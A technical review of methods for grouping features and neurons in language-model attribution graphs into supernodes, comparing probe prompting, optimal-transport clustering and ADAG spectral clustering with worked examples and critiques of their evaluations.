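Feature 74108 in layer 20, mentioned earlier, looks like a detector for "is" on the original prompt. On the probes, it always peaks on function words, mostly "is" and "the", and its strongest response by far is on the token just before "capital".

The feature fails the single-token rule because it peaks on two different words. It passes the "say X" rule because it consistently peaks on function words and is well past layer 7. Searching forward from the token where it responds most strongly immediately gives "capital", so the feature is labeled "Say (capital)" and grouped with the others of that name.

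This is probably the right answer, but the evidence for the name is weak. Only one of the five probes has "capital" right after the peak. In the others, the next content word is something else, such as "Dallas" or "Austin". The name comes from the probe with the strongest response.

The search for X also has a more basic weakness. A language model reads from left to right, so a feature's activity on "is" can't depend on the next word. In the probe "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas", the probe's writer chose "Dallas", but the model may have been predicting "Houston". The rule gives the right name only if the model would have continued the sentence the same way, and the pipeline doesn't check this. Neuronpedia lists the tokens that a feature most promotes, which would be a direct check, but the signature leaves this list out.

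Relationship names can be just as sensitive to the choice of probes. Birardi describes a layer-1 feature that Neuronpedia labels "AssemblyCulture", a technical term from programming. Probe prompting labels it "(Texas) related", and the text that activates it most strongly is a Texas government document that mentions Austin. The new label is more useful on this prompt. But the feature's total response to "Texas" was 101, against 91 for "Dallas" and 91 for "state", so a slightly different set of probes could easily have given it another name and put it in another supernode.

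### The comparison with geometric clustering

The first version compared its groups with those from two simpler clustering methods on the prompt "Michael Jordan plays", which the model completes with "basketball". Cosine clustering merges features with similar activation patterns across the tokens of the original prompt. Layer-adjacency clustering merges features at similar depths that have similar influence on the output. All three methods grouped the same features.

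| Grouping method | Peak-token consistency | Activation-pattern similarity | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | 0.425 | 0.762 | 0.124 |
| Layer adjacency | 0.301 | 0.415 | 0.707 |
| Cosine | 0.183 | 0.130 | −0.386 |

Peak-token consistency measures how often the members of a group peak on the group's most common peak token. Activation-pattern similarity measures how alike the members' responses are. The silhouette score measures how compact the groups are, on a scale from −1 to 1. Birardi argues that the first two measures are the ones that matter. He considers a low silhouette score acceptable because features that play the same role can be spread over many layers.

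Those two measures are close to what the rules already select for. The pipeline sorts features by where they peak and names most of them after a peak token, and the comparison then scores groups higher when their members peak on the same token, so the pipeline was almost certain to win on this measure. The 0.425 itself may be more informative, because it means that even in these groups, members peak on a token other than the group's usual one more than half the time. This could be partly because "say X" features with the same X can peak on "is" in one probe and "the" in another.

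The baselines were also at a disadvantage because they clustered features only by their activity on the original prompt, while the rules used responses to the probes. Clustering the probe signatures would have been a fairer comparison. Oddly, Birardi reports tuning the cosine baseline to maximize its silhouette score, but the score was −0.386, which means a typical feature was closer to another group than to its own. Either the tuning used a different distance measure from the one used for the table, or the baseline was poor.

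Birardi also reports two standard scores from Neuronpedia. Replacement is the share of influence from the input to the output that runs through the chosen features, and completeness is the share of the input to each node that comes from features or tokens in the diagram. Averaged over the five prompts, replacement fell from 0.70 for the full graph to 0.54 for the chosen features, and completeness fell from 0.90 to 0.83. These scores measure how much the diagram leaves out, so they depend on which features a user keeps and almost not at all on how those features are grouped. The three methods got practically identical scores on the Michael Jordan prompt, and a random grouping of the same features would do equally well.

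One prompt is a small sample, and the 2025 comparison has no significance tests. In the revision, Birardi and Paulo write that no standard baseline for grouping exists. They instead put most of their effort into swapping one entity's supernodes for another's and checking whether the model's answer changes to match.

### From Dallas to Oakland

A good supernode should also appear for similar questions. Birardi compared the Dallas graph with the graph for the same question about Oakland, where the answer is Sacramento. Of the 39 Dallas features, 25 (64%) responded in nearly the same way in the Oakland version. Their average layer was 6.3 out of 26, compared with 16.4 for the other 14. Birardi concludes that early layers do general processing for this kind of question, while late layers specialize in producing the particular answer.

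That is plausible, but the design of the test favours it. The two prompts are identical up to the city's name, so the model's activity on "The capital of the state containing" is exactly the same in both, and early features that detect those words are bound to be active in both. The first version adds that most of the features that did not carry over are "say X" features. This is also partly a result of the rules, which don't allow a "say X" feature before layer 7.

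The pair was also unusual. When Birardi and Paulo looked at all 50 states, they found that Dallas and Oakland overlap more than about 93% of pairs do, and that typical overlap is 10 to 15 percentage points lower. The pattern across layers did hold for state capitals, where two states' graphs share 54% of their combined features in the early layers and 29% in the late ones. For paintings the difference was much smaller, and the middle layers overlapped slightly more than the early ones.

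The revision also compares the supernodes assigned to shared features. The Dallas and Oakland graphs have 148 features in common, and 119 of these were assigned to the same supernode in both. They carry about half of the influence in each graph. Of the other 29, fifteen moved from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)", four moved from "Texas" to "California", and six made similar moves. Birardi and Paulo count these 25 as correct, because the supernode's name changes with the question, and treat only the remaining four as real inconsistencies.

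A feature that helps the model say "Austin" on one prompt and "Sacramento" on another is not specific to Austin. It more likely promotes capital cities, or place names in general, and probe prompting names it "Say (Austin)" because "Austin" is the next content word in the probe. Lindsey and colleagues kept "say a capital" and "say Austin" apart in their hand-made Dallas graph, and the two groups reacted differently to steering. Probe prompting probably puts some of the general features into the specific group. An analyst who found a large "Say (Austin)" supernode spread over many layers might conclude that the model has many features specific to Austin, when many of them promote capitals in general.

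Comparing graphs for similar questions would be an easy way to catch names that are too specific. A feature that appears under a different answer in each graph should get a general name. The pipeline doesn't make this comparison because it groups each prompt's features separately.

Groups were less stable for other subjects. Across pairs of state-capital graphs, 77% of the shared features stayed in the same supernode and 7% ended up in unrelated ones. For books, the figures were 48% and 40%. Birardi and Paulo suspect that their keyword matching handles literary names such as "Anna Karenina" badly. If so, the problem is in how the groups were checked rather than in the groups themselves, but they haven't tested this.

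### Rules that a user can check

The best argument for probe prompting is that a user can trace every decision. If a feature ends up in the wrong group, the user can see which threshold put it there, change it in the online demo and rerun the grouping. The rules always give the same groups for the same probes, whereas Patel and colleagues' pipeline may sort the same features differently on a second run. Their pipeline does give a reason for each group, but that reason may not be what produced the grouping.

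The probes are less predictable. In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them with some randomness, and Birardi reviewed them by hand, rejecting any that were malformed or repeated another's meaning. Two users who start from the same prompt may therefore get different probes, and so different names and supernodes. Users can audit only the steps after this one.

The thresholds come from the judgment of one person, Birardi, who printed out feature activations, annotated them by hand over several days and adjusted the numbers until the results looked right. The 2025 paper describes the tuning examples as held out, but its appendix states that all the tuning used circuits that were also in the evaluation. It also lists a systematic test of the thresholds as future work.

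The revision includes a partial robustness test. Birardi and Paulo collected about 8,000 features from the four families of questions and moved each of the four main thresholds up and down by 10%. Between 0.05% and 1.5% of the features changed roles, depending on the threshold. This is reassuring because it means few features sit on a boundary, but some of the stability comes from having so few probes. A score that is a share of five peaks can't fall between 0.8 and 1, so any threshold from 0.81 to 0.99 gives the same result. The test also covers only roles, although a feature's supernode depends on its name as well, and it left the wording of the probes and the seven-token window unchanged. Rewriting the probes several times and counting how many features change supernodes would be a harder test, and probably a more revealing one.

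To test whether the four roles match natural divisions in the data, Birardi and Paulo ran several clustering algorithms on the six numbers the rules use. The algorithms favoured between 8 and 13 clusters, not four. When they forced one algorithm to find four, its clusters agreed with the rules at about 0.51 on the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement was highest for products, at 0.60, and lowest for paintings, at 0.24.

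The single-token detectors consistently split into two populations. Birardi and Paulo attribute this to a fallback rule that assigns features to the detector role when they fit no other role. Such a feature can share a name with a true detector and end up in the same supernode without behaving like one. The roles are therefore a reasonable first way to sort features, but a user should check the members of any detector group.

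The layer conditions are harder to justify outside Gemma-2-2B, the model they came from. That model has 26 layers, and "layer 7 or later" reflects where "say X" features tend to appear in it. On the Dallas prompt, the condition keeps seven layer-0 features that also peak on "is" out of the "say X" groups, which is reasonable because the model has done little computation toward an answer by layer 0. In a model with 12 or 80 layers, the boundary would be somewhere else, and someone would have to find it by hand. Birardi recommends treating the thresholds as defaults to adjust, which is sensible but makes the method less automatic.

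Prompts in other languages are a bigger obstacle. Birardi ran the English pipeline on the French prompt "le contraire de 'petit' est" ("the opposite of 'small' is") and got no valid supernodes. The probes were in English, and the list of function words included no French, so the pipeline didn't treat "est" as a function word. French probes, a longer list of words to ignore and some manual corrections improved the result, but Birardi still calls the method unreliable in languages other than English.

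Even in English, the software searches forward from "of" when it should usually search backward, so in "capital of Texas" it picks "Texas" instead of "capital". The 2025 paper lists this as a known fault. Code and mathematics would need entirely new lists, with symbols such as "=" in place of "is".

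## Grouping by the texts on which features fire

Probe prompting compares features on a few sentences written for the purpose, but features can also be compared on all the ordinary text where they fire. Two features that fire in the same kinds of places probably detect the same thing, even if they come from layers far apart. Analysts use this evidence when they compare two features' snippets. Software can make the comparison directly, without written descriptions and the errors they introduce.

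Cao and colleagues developed the fullest version of this idea. They treat each feature as a weighted collection of contexts and compare features by the distance between their collections. Earlier methods compared features by how often they fire together or by what they write into the model.

### Features that fire together

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* counted how often features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small fire on the same tokens, across 10 million tokens of text. One of its measures, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of tokens on which both features fire by the number on which at least one does. Many of the feature communities it found were chains of near-copies, with one feature in each layer.

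In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used a coarser measure, counting two features as related if they fired within the same block of 256 tokens. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, this produced very broad clusters, such as one for code and mathematics and another for English prose.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, came closer to supernodes by grouping features one prompt at a time. They linked features in adjacent layers of Gemma-2-2B if their activations across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9, dropped features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary tokens, and treated each connected set as a component. A prompt about China's capital gave one component for China and another for capital cities. Suppressing some components and amplifying others gave the intended answer at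 least 90% of the time for facts about countries, but less than half the time for tasks such as putting a verb in the past tense.

Deng and colleagues also tried to identify components from their features' descriptions. None of the components from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

Co-activation has two weaknesses as a basis for supernodes. It can separate features that an analyst would merge on the Dallas question, such as one for "Houston" and one for "Fort Worth", which may never fire on the same token. On a single short prompt, it can also group unrelated features, because any two features that fire only on "Dallas" are perfectly correlated.

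### Why decoder vectors fall short

Two features with similar decoder vectors write in similar directions, so they might mean similar things. Comparing these vectors takes little compute because it requires no text. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) pair each feature in one layer with a feature in another by minimizing the squared distance between their decoder vectors. They first scale each vector by the feature's activation threshold, since hidden states (the model's internal vectors at each token) grow in magnitude with depth. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) use cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' lengths.

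Both approaches work best between neighbouring layers. When Balagansky and colleagues had a language model compare the descriptions of matched features, the similarity declined steadily with distance and remained significant for about five layers. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers. Each layer has its own autoencoder, trained on that layer's activity, and the model represents concepts differently from layer to layer, so the direction that represents Texas in layer 5 may not represent it in layer 20.

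Laptev and colleagues therefore match features one layer at a time and chain the matches, but the errors accumulate. When Cao and colleagues matched GPT-2 features between layers 5 and 11 by cosine similarity, a language model judged 20.0% of the direct matches to be similar in meaning, but only 7.8% of the chained ones.

Decoder cosine similarity can miss related features even in adjacent layers. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for cases where an MLP feature and an earlier residual-stream feature together affect a feature in the residual stream just after that MLP. They removed the MLP feature in each case and counted the effect as strong if the target feature changed by at least two standard deviations. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, they found 38,125 strong effects. In 88.0% of these, neither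 earlier feature had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the target. The figure was 53.6% in a partial check on Gemma-3-4B.

High similarity was still informative, since the effect was strong in 70.2% of cases where the MLP feature and the target had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The result is mainly evidence against using cosine similarity to trace causes. It is weaker evidence against using similarity to form groups, because a Dallas feature can drive a Texas feature without resembling it, and an analyst would put the two in separate groups.

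### Measuring the distance between two features

Cao and colleagues leave decoder vectors out entirely. They run the model over a large body of text and keep the 500 token positions where each feature fires most strongly. Each position t gets a weight proportional to the feature's activation there, so that feature i's weights add up to 1:

w_i(t) = a_i(t) / Σ_s a_i(s)

The positions then need coordinates that mean the same thing for every feature. All the layers process the same tokens, so Cao and colleagues describe position t by joining the hidden states of all L layers at that token into one long vector:

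z_t = [ x_t(1), x_t(2), …, x_t(L) ]

A feature from layer 3 and a feature from layer 20 thus both become sets of weighted points in the same space. The distance between them is the least cost of moving one set of weights onto the other, which mathematicians call the Wasserstein or optimal-transport distance:

D(i, j) = min over π of Σ_p Σ_q π(p, q) · c(z_p, z_q)

Here π(p, q) is the amount of weight moved from context p of the first feature to context q of the second, and c is the straight-line distance between the two contexts. The amounts leaving p must add up to w_i(p), and those arriving at q must add up to w_j(q).

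Suppose two features both fire on contexts A and B, which are a distance of 1 apart. The first feature has weights of 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B, and the second has 0.25 on A and 0.75 on B. Turning the first set of weights into the second requires moving 0.5 from A to B, so the distance between the features is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

Two features can be near neighbours even if their contexts don't overlap. If one fires on "Houston" and the other on "Fort Worth", and the model's hidden states at those words are close, moving weight from one to the other adds little to the distance between the features. The method should also help to separate features for X from "say X" features, because the two kinds fire on different words, where the hidden states are quite different.

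The final step is agglomerative clustering. The software computes the distance between every pair of nodes in the circuit (19,900 pairs for 200 nodes) and merges the closest nodes and groups until it reaches the number of supernodes the user requested.

The distance limits these groups in three ways. It ignores what a feature does to the output, so it can group together the opposing features that Arora and colleagues describe. It is also the same on every prompt, because the contexts come from general text, so the feature for law and government in Texas may be grouped with legal features even when only its connection to Texas matters. Finally, hidden states get larger in later layers, so straight-line distance probably gives those layers more weight. Cao and colleagues call the straight-line distance their method's main limitation because it assumes that the model's representation space is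 flat.

### The margin theorem

A feature's top 500 contexts are only a sample, and another body of text would give somewhat different ones. Cao and colleagues prove that if the weighted points shift only slightly as a result, the distance also changes only slightly. They also prove that multiplying all of a feature's activations by a constant leaves the distance unchanged, because the same positions stay at the top with the same weights. This helps when comparing features from layers with very different activation sizes.

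A theorem about supernodes gives a condition under which sampling error does not change a feature's group. It assumes that each supernode has a centre in the shared space and that a feature belongs to the supernode whose centre is nearest on average across the feature's contexts. The margin is the difference between the feature's average distances to the nearest and second-nearest centres. If the feature's sampled distribution is within half the margin of the distribution that unlimited text would give, the feature is assigned to the same supernode under both.

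For example, suppose a feature's average distance is 2 from the Texas centre and 3 from the law centre, so its margin is 1. With a sampling error of 0.4 in each distance, the two could at worst become 2.4 and 2.6, and the feature would still be grouped with Texas. With an error of 0.6, they could become 2.6 and 2.4, and the feature would move to the law group.

Cao and colleagues therefore advise merging features with large margins and leaving those near a boundary ungrouped, or at least marking them as uncertain. This is sensible, and a margin is a more precise guide than a language model's judgment that a feature is weak or isolated. But their own algorithm, agglomerative clustering, doesn't use centres and puts every node into some supernode. A user could compute a centre for each finished group and remove the nodes with the smallest margins.

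Choosing a cut-off would be harder, because it depends on the size of the sampling error. Cao and colleagues estimate that in d > 2 dimensions, the number of samples needed grows as (1/margin)^d. If the contexts effectively vary in ten dimensions, halving the margin requires about a thousand times as many samples. The theorem also guarantees only that more text would not change a feature's group, which could still be one that no analyst would make.

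### How recognizable the groups are

Cao and colleagues tested the method on 200 passages of 128 tokens, chosen from those where the model gave the correct next token a probability of at least 90%. Unlike the attribution graphs described so far, their circuits have sparse autoencoder features as nodes, taken from the MLP outputs of Gemma-2-2B and from the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Cao and colleagues selected the most important features by attribution patching, which uses the model's gradients to estimate each one's effect on the output. The distance requires only activations and hidden states, so it should work for transcoder features too, but these experiments don't cover them.

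For each passage, a 50-node circuit was compressed into 5 supernodes and a 200-node circuit into 20. To score a supernode, six of its features were drawn at random. Llama 3.3 70B read the texts that activate three of them and wrote a caption for the group. It was then given the other three, mixed with three features from other supernodes, and had to pick out the members. Random guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

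The baselines clustered the features in the same circuits by their decoder vectors, by a gradient estimate of how much one feature contributes to another, or by asking gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to sort them.

| Grouping method | Gemma, 50 nodes | GPT-2, 50 nodes | Gemma, 200 nodes | GPT-2, 200 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 60.5% | 68.8% | 64.0% | 73.7% |
| Decoder vectors, cosine | 51.9% | 69.0% | 55.2% | 71.8% |
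| Decoder vectors, squared distance | 54.9% | 55.7% | 62.0% | 72.0% |
| Attribution patching | 50.3% | 63.9% | 52.7% | 65.4% |
| Language model | 58.2% | 65.4% | too large | too large |

Optimal transport came first in three of the four tests and practically tied for first in the other. It never led the best baseline by more than 2.3 points, with 90% confidence intervals of roughly one to two points either side. All the methods used the same passages, so a consistent lead is a little more convincing than the overlapping intervals suggest.

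In absolute terms, the judge did only modestly better than guessing, at 60.5%, so many of the Gemma groups have no theme that a reader could easily recognize. This may be partly because the clustering had to sort every node into exactly five groups, however many natural groups there were. Cao and colleagues used different numbers for their worked examples, such as seven groups for the Dallas circuit, and the method has no rule for choosing the number.

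The test also measures only part of what makes a good supernode, because the judge writes its caption from activating texts and not from the features' effects. The distance compares activating texts too, so the score favours this method over one that groups features by effect. A group could still score well if it mixed features that promote an output with features that suppress it.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the method needs the whole distribution by replacing each feature's weighted contexts with their average position. Averaging loses information, since a feature that fires equally on A and B has the same average position as one that fires only on a context halfway between them, although the transport distance between the two features is 0.5. With averages, the score on the 50-node Gemma circuits fell from 60.5% to 56.4%, and the other three scores fell by two or three points.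 These drops would erase most or all of the method's lead over decoder vectors.

Optimal transport's lead over cosine similarity was much larger in matching single features between layers, where a language model judged whether the captions of each pair were similar. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, optimal transport found a similar feature 58.6% of the time, against 20.4% for cosine similarity. Between layers 0 and 25, the figures were 34.8% and 8.4%. On GPT-2, though, the two methods scored about the same in adjacent layers, at 68.2% and 66.2%.

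The difference between the two models may come from where their autoencoders are placed. The residual stream carries a feature from one layer to the next in much the same direction, so decoder vectors can help match features across layers. An MLP's output contains only what that layer adds, so the same concept is less likely to have the same direction in different layers. If this explanation is right, decoder vectors should also work poorly for grouping transcoder features, which write to MLP outputs too.

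### Groups that recur across circuits

An analyst who has labelled a supernode on one prompt would like to reuse it on the next. Cao and colleagues looked for sets of features, which they call modular feature groups, that repeatedly appear together in the same supernode.

They collected about 18,000 passages with confident predictions and clustered them into 500 behaviours according to the model's hidden states at the last token. One behaviour was continuing a numbered sequence, and another was closing an HTML tag. For a few behaviours that looked interesting, they built a 200-node circuit for each passage and compressed it into 10 supernodes. They then scored every pair of features u and v by

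J(u, v) = n(u, v) / ( n(u) + n(v) − n(u, v) )

where n(u) is the number of circuits that contain u, and n(u, v) is the number in which u and v share a supernode. If u appears in 40 circuits, v in 30, and they share a supernode in 20, the score is 20 / 50 = 0.4. Clustering these scores gives the modular groups.

For numbered sequences, one group detects opening parentheses. Another contains induction features, which respond when the text repeats or continues an earlier pattern. One of these features fires on "03", once the sequence is under way, but not on "02". For HTML, one group detects tag names and another detects the characters that begin a closing tag.

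These groups make sense, but their recurrence across circuits is weaker evidence of a shared function than it looks. The distance between two features is the same in every circuit, so features close enough to merge in one will usually merge in the next, even if their roles differ. Recurrence is stronger evidence for Deng and colleagues' components, which depend on the model's activity on each prompt. The main China component was identical for prompts about the country's capital and prompts about its currency.

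## Grouping by attribution patterns

Unlike optimal transport, ADAG, whose tracing code Patel and colleagues borrowed for their neuron graphs, compares units by what they do on the prompts under study. It measures how much each input token drives a unit and how much the unit adds to each candidate output, then merges units that match on both. A language model describes and names the groups only after ADAG has formed them.

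Arora, Wu, Steinhardt and Schwettmann, of Transluce and Stanford, released ADAG in April 2026. Most of their experiments use the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The method doesn't depend on using neurons, as Friedman and Song (2026) note in *Circuit-Diff*, so it should work on transcoder features too.

### Causes and effects at a distance

Activating texts and promoted tokens describe a feature only at the token where it fires. Attention may have carried the information that activated it from much earlier in the text, and the feature may also act through later layers or at later positions.

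An automatic description of a neuron can be accurate without explaining what the neuron does. For example, one neuron in layer 23 of Llama is described as responding to the word "is" in text about state capitals. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the companion paper to ADAG, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered this neuron on 50 questions like the one about Dallas. On most of them, changing its activation was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

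In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) found similar cases among the transcoder features of Gemma-2-2B. One feature in layer 21 fires on "on" and on certain verbs, such as "proposed". Its main effect is to produce phrases like "based on" and "the basis of", sometimes several words later. Another, in layer 12, fires on texts with no obvious common theme. They traced the earlier tokens that reached it through attention and found words that refer back to something already mentioned, such as "this", "former" and "latter".

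Arora and colleagues measured how common such distant links are among Llama's neurons. They found that neurons in later layers get most of their attribution from the beginning-of-string token, a special marker that opens every text. They also took the neurons that contributed most to a predicted token and counted how many tokens back they fired. The distances were greater for neurons in early layers than for those in late ones.

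Some of these measurements support the argument better than others. The opening marker is the same in every text, so it can't be the content that activates a neuron. Arora and colleagues suspect an attention sink, in which attention heads attend to the first token when they have no useful information to retrieve. The output measurements are stronger evidence, though mostly about early layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues generated 15 tokens after each feature fired and found that in deeper layers, most of the direct influence fell on the first generated token. The promoted tokens are therefore a reasonable guide for many late features. Early features rarely affected the output directly, and the test doesn't measure their effects through later features.

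The opening marker also causes a practical problem. Suppose two late neurons each get 80% of their attribution from it, and one gets the remaining 20% from "Dallas" while the other gets it from "capital". The cosine similarity of their inputs would be 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.94, although they respond to different words. ADAG therefore drops the marker from the comparison, which reduces the similarity to 0. This is sensible, but ADAG then compares late neurons on only a minority of their attribution.

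### The neuron graphs

ADAG starts from the kind of neuron graph that Arora and colleagues describe in the companion paper. Like the local replacement model, their method freezes attention patterns and normalization factors, but it uses no transcoder. It also freezes the nonlinear part of each neuron's activation function at the value it took, so every remaining step is linear. Where the model multiplies two activations, the method halves the gradient to keep the total attribution the same from layer to layer.

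A neuron's score is then its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to it. Arora and colleagues trace from the five most likely next tokens and keep each neuron that accounts for at least 0.5% of those tokens' combined logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities). Because the nodes are the model's own neurons, the graphs have no error nodes. The circuits are also compact. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the Llama base model's behaviour almost perfectly.

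A graph of two hundred neurons is still too large to read. The Dallas graph had 257, from which Arora and colleagues picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these by hand into the same six kinds of group that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude, and left the other 234 out of the diagram. They end the companion paper by calling for a principled way to cluster neurons, and ADAG is their attempt to provide one.

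### Two profiles for each neuron

The first profile is the neuron's input attribution. For a neuron i with activation a_i, it has one entry for each token t in the prompt:

attr_i(t) = Σ_d e_d(t) · ∂a_i / ∂e_d(t)

Here e(t) is the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, and d indexes the entries of that vector. The result estimates how much of the neuron's activation came from that token. It is positive if the token raised the activation and negative if the token lowered it.

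The second profile is the neuron's output contribution. It has one entry for each candidate next token k, where y_k is that token's logit:

contrib_i(k) = a_i · ∂y_k / ∂a_i

If a neuron has an activation of 2, and each unit of activation raises the "Austin" logit by 0.3 and lowers the "Texas" logit by 0.1, the neuron contributes 0.6 to "Austin" and −0.2 to "Texas".

The signs in the second profile distinguish features that promote an answer from features that suppress it. Co-activation and optimal transport can't make this distinction because both depend only on where features fire.

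### One score for each pair

ADAG needs a single number for how alike two neurons are. It computes this number in four steps:

1. On each prompt, take the cosine similarity of the two neurons' input profiles, and separately that of their output profiles.
2. Replace any negative similarity with zero.
3. Combine the two with a harmonic mean.
4. Average the results over the prompts on which both neurons appear in the graph.

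If a and b are the two similarities after the second step, the harmonic mean is

H(a, b) = 2ab / (a + b)

and it is 0 if either of them is 0. It is never more than twice the smaller value, so a pair scores high only if the neurons match on both inputs and outputs.

This example uses three made-up neurons on the Dallas prompt. Neuron A gets 1 unit of attribution from "state" and 2 from "Dallas", and adds 1 to the logit of "Austin". Neuron B gets all its attribution from "Dallas", and adds 3 to "Austin" and 4 to "Texas". Neuron C has the same input attribution as B, but subtracts 4 from "Austin" and adds 3 to "Texas".

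A and B have an input similarity of about 0.9 and an output similarity of 3/5 = 0.6, so their score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.72. A and C also have an input similarity of 0.9, but their output similarity is −4/5 = −0.8. The second step sets this to 0, so their score is 0.

A plain mean would treat A and C quite differently, giving them a score of 0.05 (the mean of 0.9 and −0.8). Means can be negative, but spectral clustering, which ADAG uses to form the groups, needs scores between 0 and 1. Arora and colleagues tested two fixes. One rescales the mean m to (m + 1)/2, which gives 0.525 for this pair. The other replaces negative means with zero, which leaves 0.05. The table applies the three rules to four kinds of pair.

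| Pair | Input similarity | Output similarity | Harmonic mean | Plain mean, negatives set to 0 | Plain mean, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar inputs and outputs (A and B) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Similar inputs, nearly unrelated outputs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Similar inputs, opposed outputs (A and C) | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| Nothing in common | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

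Rescaling is the worst choice for this purpose because it makes the opposed pair look slightly more alike than two neurons with nothing in common. Setting negative means to zero handles the opposed pair well, but it still gives a similarity of 0.50 to neurons that share a trigger and have different effects. This is a problem on a short prompt about one city, where many neurons share a trigger.

The score uses cosine similarity, which ignores size, so a neuron that barely affects the answer can match one that determines it. The two profiles also cover only the input tokens and the outputs, and leave out everything in between. A neuron that detects "Dallas" and one that represents Texas can both trace back to the token "Dallas" and push towards "Austin", even though the first drives the second. ADAG's groups for the capital questions include one that it labelled "Dallas Texas".

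### Spectral clustering

Spectral clustering treats the scores as a network in which each neuron is a point and the link between any two neurons is as strong as their similarity. It aims to divide the network into k groups by cutting weak links and keeping strong ones. Checking every possible division would take too long, so the method uses linear algebra to give each neuron a position, then groups neurons that are close together.

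The positions come from a matrix called the normalized Laplacian:

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

where S holds the similarities, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total similarity to all the others. An eigenvector of L assigns one number to each neuron. If its eigenvalue is small, strongly linked neurons get similar numbers. In the extreme case, where the network consists of separate pieces with no links between them, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of pieces, as *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains.

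The method takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which gives each neuron k coordinates, and then runs k-means on these coordinates. *Hypergraph Overlapping Community Detection for Brain Networks* (2025) describes the same procedure for finding communities in a network. K-means places k centres, then repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points until nothing changes.

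For example, suppose that, of four neurons, neurons 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.72, as do neurons 3 and 4, and every other pair has 0.04. Each neuron's total is 0.72 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.80, and the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.2, 1.9 and 1.9. The eigenvector for 0 has the same value for all four neurons, so it doesn't separate them. The eigenvector for 0.2 is 1 for neurons 1 and 2 and −1 for neurons 3 and 4. With k = 2, the neurons therefore fall on two distinct points, one for each pair, and k-means recovers the pairs.

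### The comparison with simpler methods

Arora and colleagues compared their method with k-means, Ward's method, standard spectral clustering, and variants of their own method. The variants used the plain mean, with either way of handling negative values, or an unnormalized Laplacian. At both 16 and 64 clusters, they measured how evenly the neurons were spread over the groups, the silhouette score, and the share of pairs within a group that have opposing effects on the output.

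Arora and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because it gave the lowest share of opposing pairs while keeping the groups balanced and cohesive. The low share is partly built in, since the harmonic mean gives a score of 0 to any pair whose output profiles point in opposite directions. Birardi's comparison had the same weakness, because it rewarded groups for the property that formed them. But the measure matters more here, because a low share is useful whichever method formed the groups. If a supernode contains some neurons that promote "Austin" and others that suppress it, its total effect can be close to zero even though its members have large effects, and a reader would wrongly dismiss it.

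Two opposed neurons with a score of 0 are unlikely to share a group, but spectral clustering can still join them through a third. Suppose three neurons have nearly the same input, and the first and third each have an output similarity of 0.6 to the second. The first and third can still have an output similarity of −0.28 to each other. In that case, their strong links to the second put the opposed pair in one supernode. A final check of each group for opposed members would be easy to add.

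The separation seems to work fairly well in practice. In the Llama graph for the Dallas question, ADAG gave 11 of the 25 groups names such as "not[southern capitals]", which indicate that a group suppresses an output. Patel and colleagues have a written rule that suppressing features need their own groups, but their judge has to infer suppression from a description, while ADAG gets the sign directly from the gradient.

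### Loose groups and a fixed number of them

The silhouette scores were low, so many neurons are almost as close to another group as to their own. A likely explanation is that neurons don't fall into clean groups by role. Some help with several states, for instance, and others serve both the step from city to state and the step from state to capital. Birardi defends low scores on the grounds that one role can be spread over many layers, but that doesn't apply to ADAG, whose similarity score doesn't use layers. ADAG may still be the right choice over its variants, because the silhouette scores were only one part of the comparison. But the borders between groups are best treated as approximate, and ADAG doesn't mark which neurons lie near one.

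Another problem is that Arora and colleagues set the number of groups by hand. They used 64 for the 50 capital questions, 256 for a set of addition problems, and 20 for a study of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give harmful advice. The jailbreak study's 417 neurons fell into groups of a manageable 9 to 51 members, but nothing in the method shows that 20 groups is better than 15 or 30.

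Setting the number of groups too high splits real groups, and setting it too low forces unrelated neurons together. The 64 groups show some signs of both. Several have names that suggest they suppress answers in general, such as "not[direct capital answers]", "not[capital city answers]" and "not[factual city answers]", and an analyst might merge them. Others seem to pool unrelated states. One promotes the abbreviations for both Ohio and Oklahoma, and another combines Delaware with Wyoming.

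Choosing the number of groups from the data should be possible. In the four-neuron example, the second eigenvalue is 0.2 and the third is 1.9, which suggests two groups. Real graphs probably would not show such a clear jump, given their low silhouette scores. Density-based clustering is an alternative that needs no preset number of groups and can leave outliers ungrouped, whereas spectral clustering assigns every neuron to a group. Golimblevskaia and colleagues use density-based clustering to sort the texts that activate a single feature according to the upstream features and attention heads that caused the activation.

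### A family of related prompts

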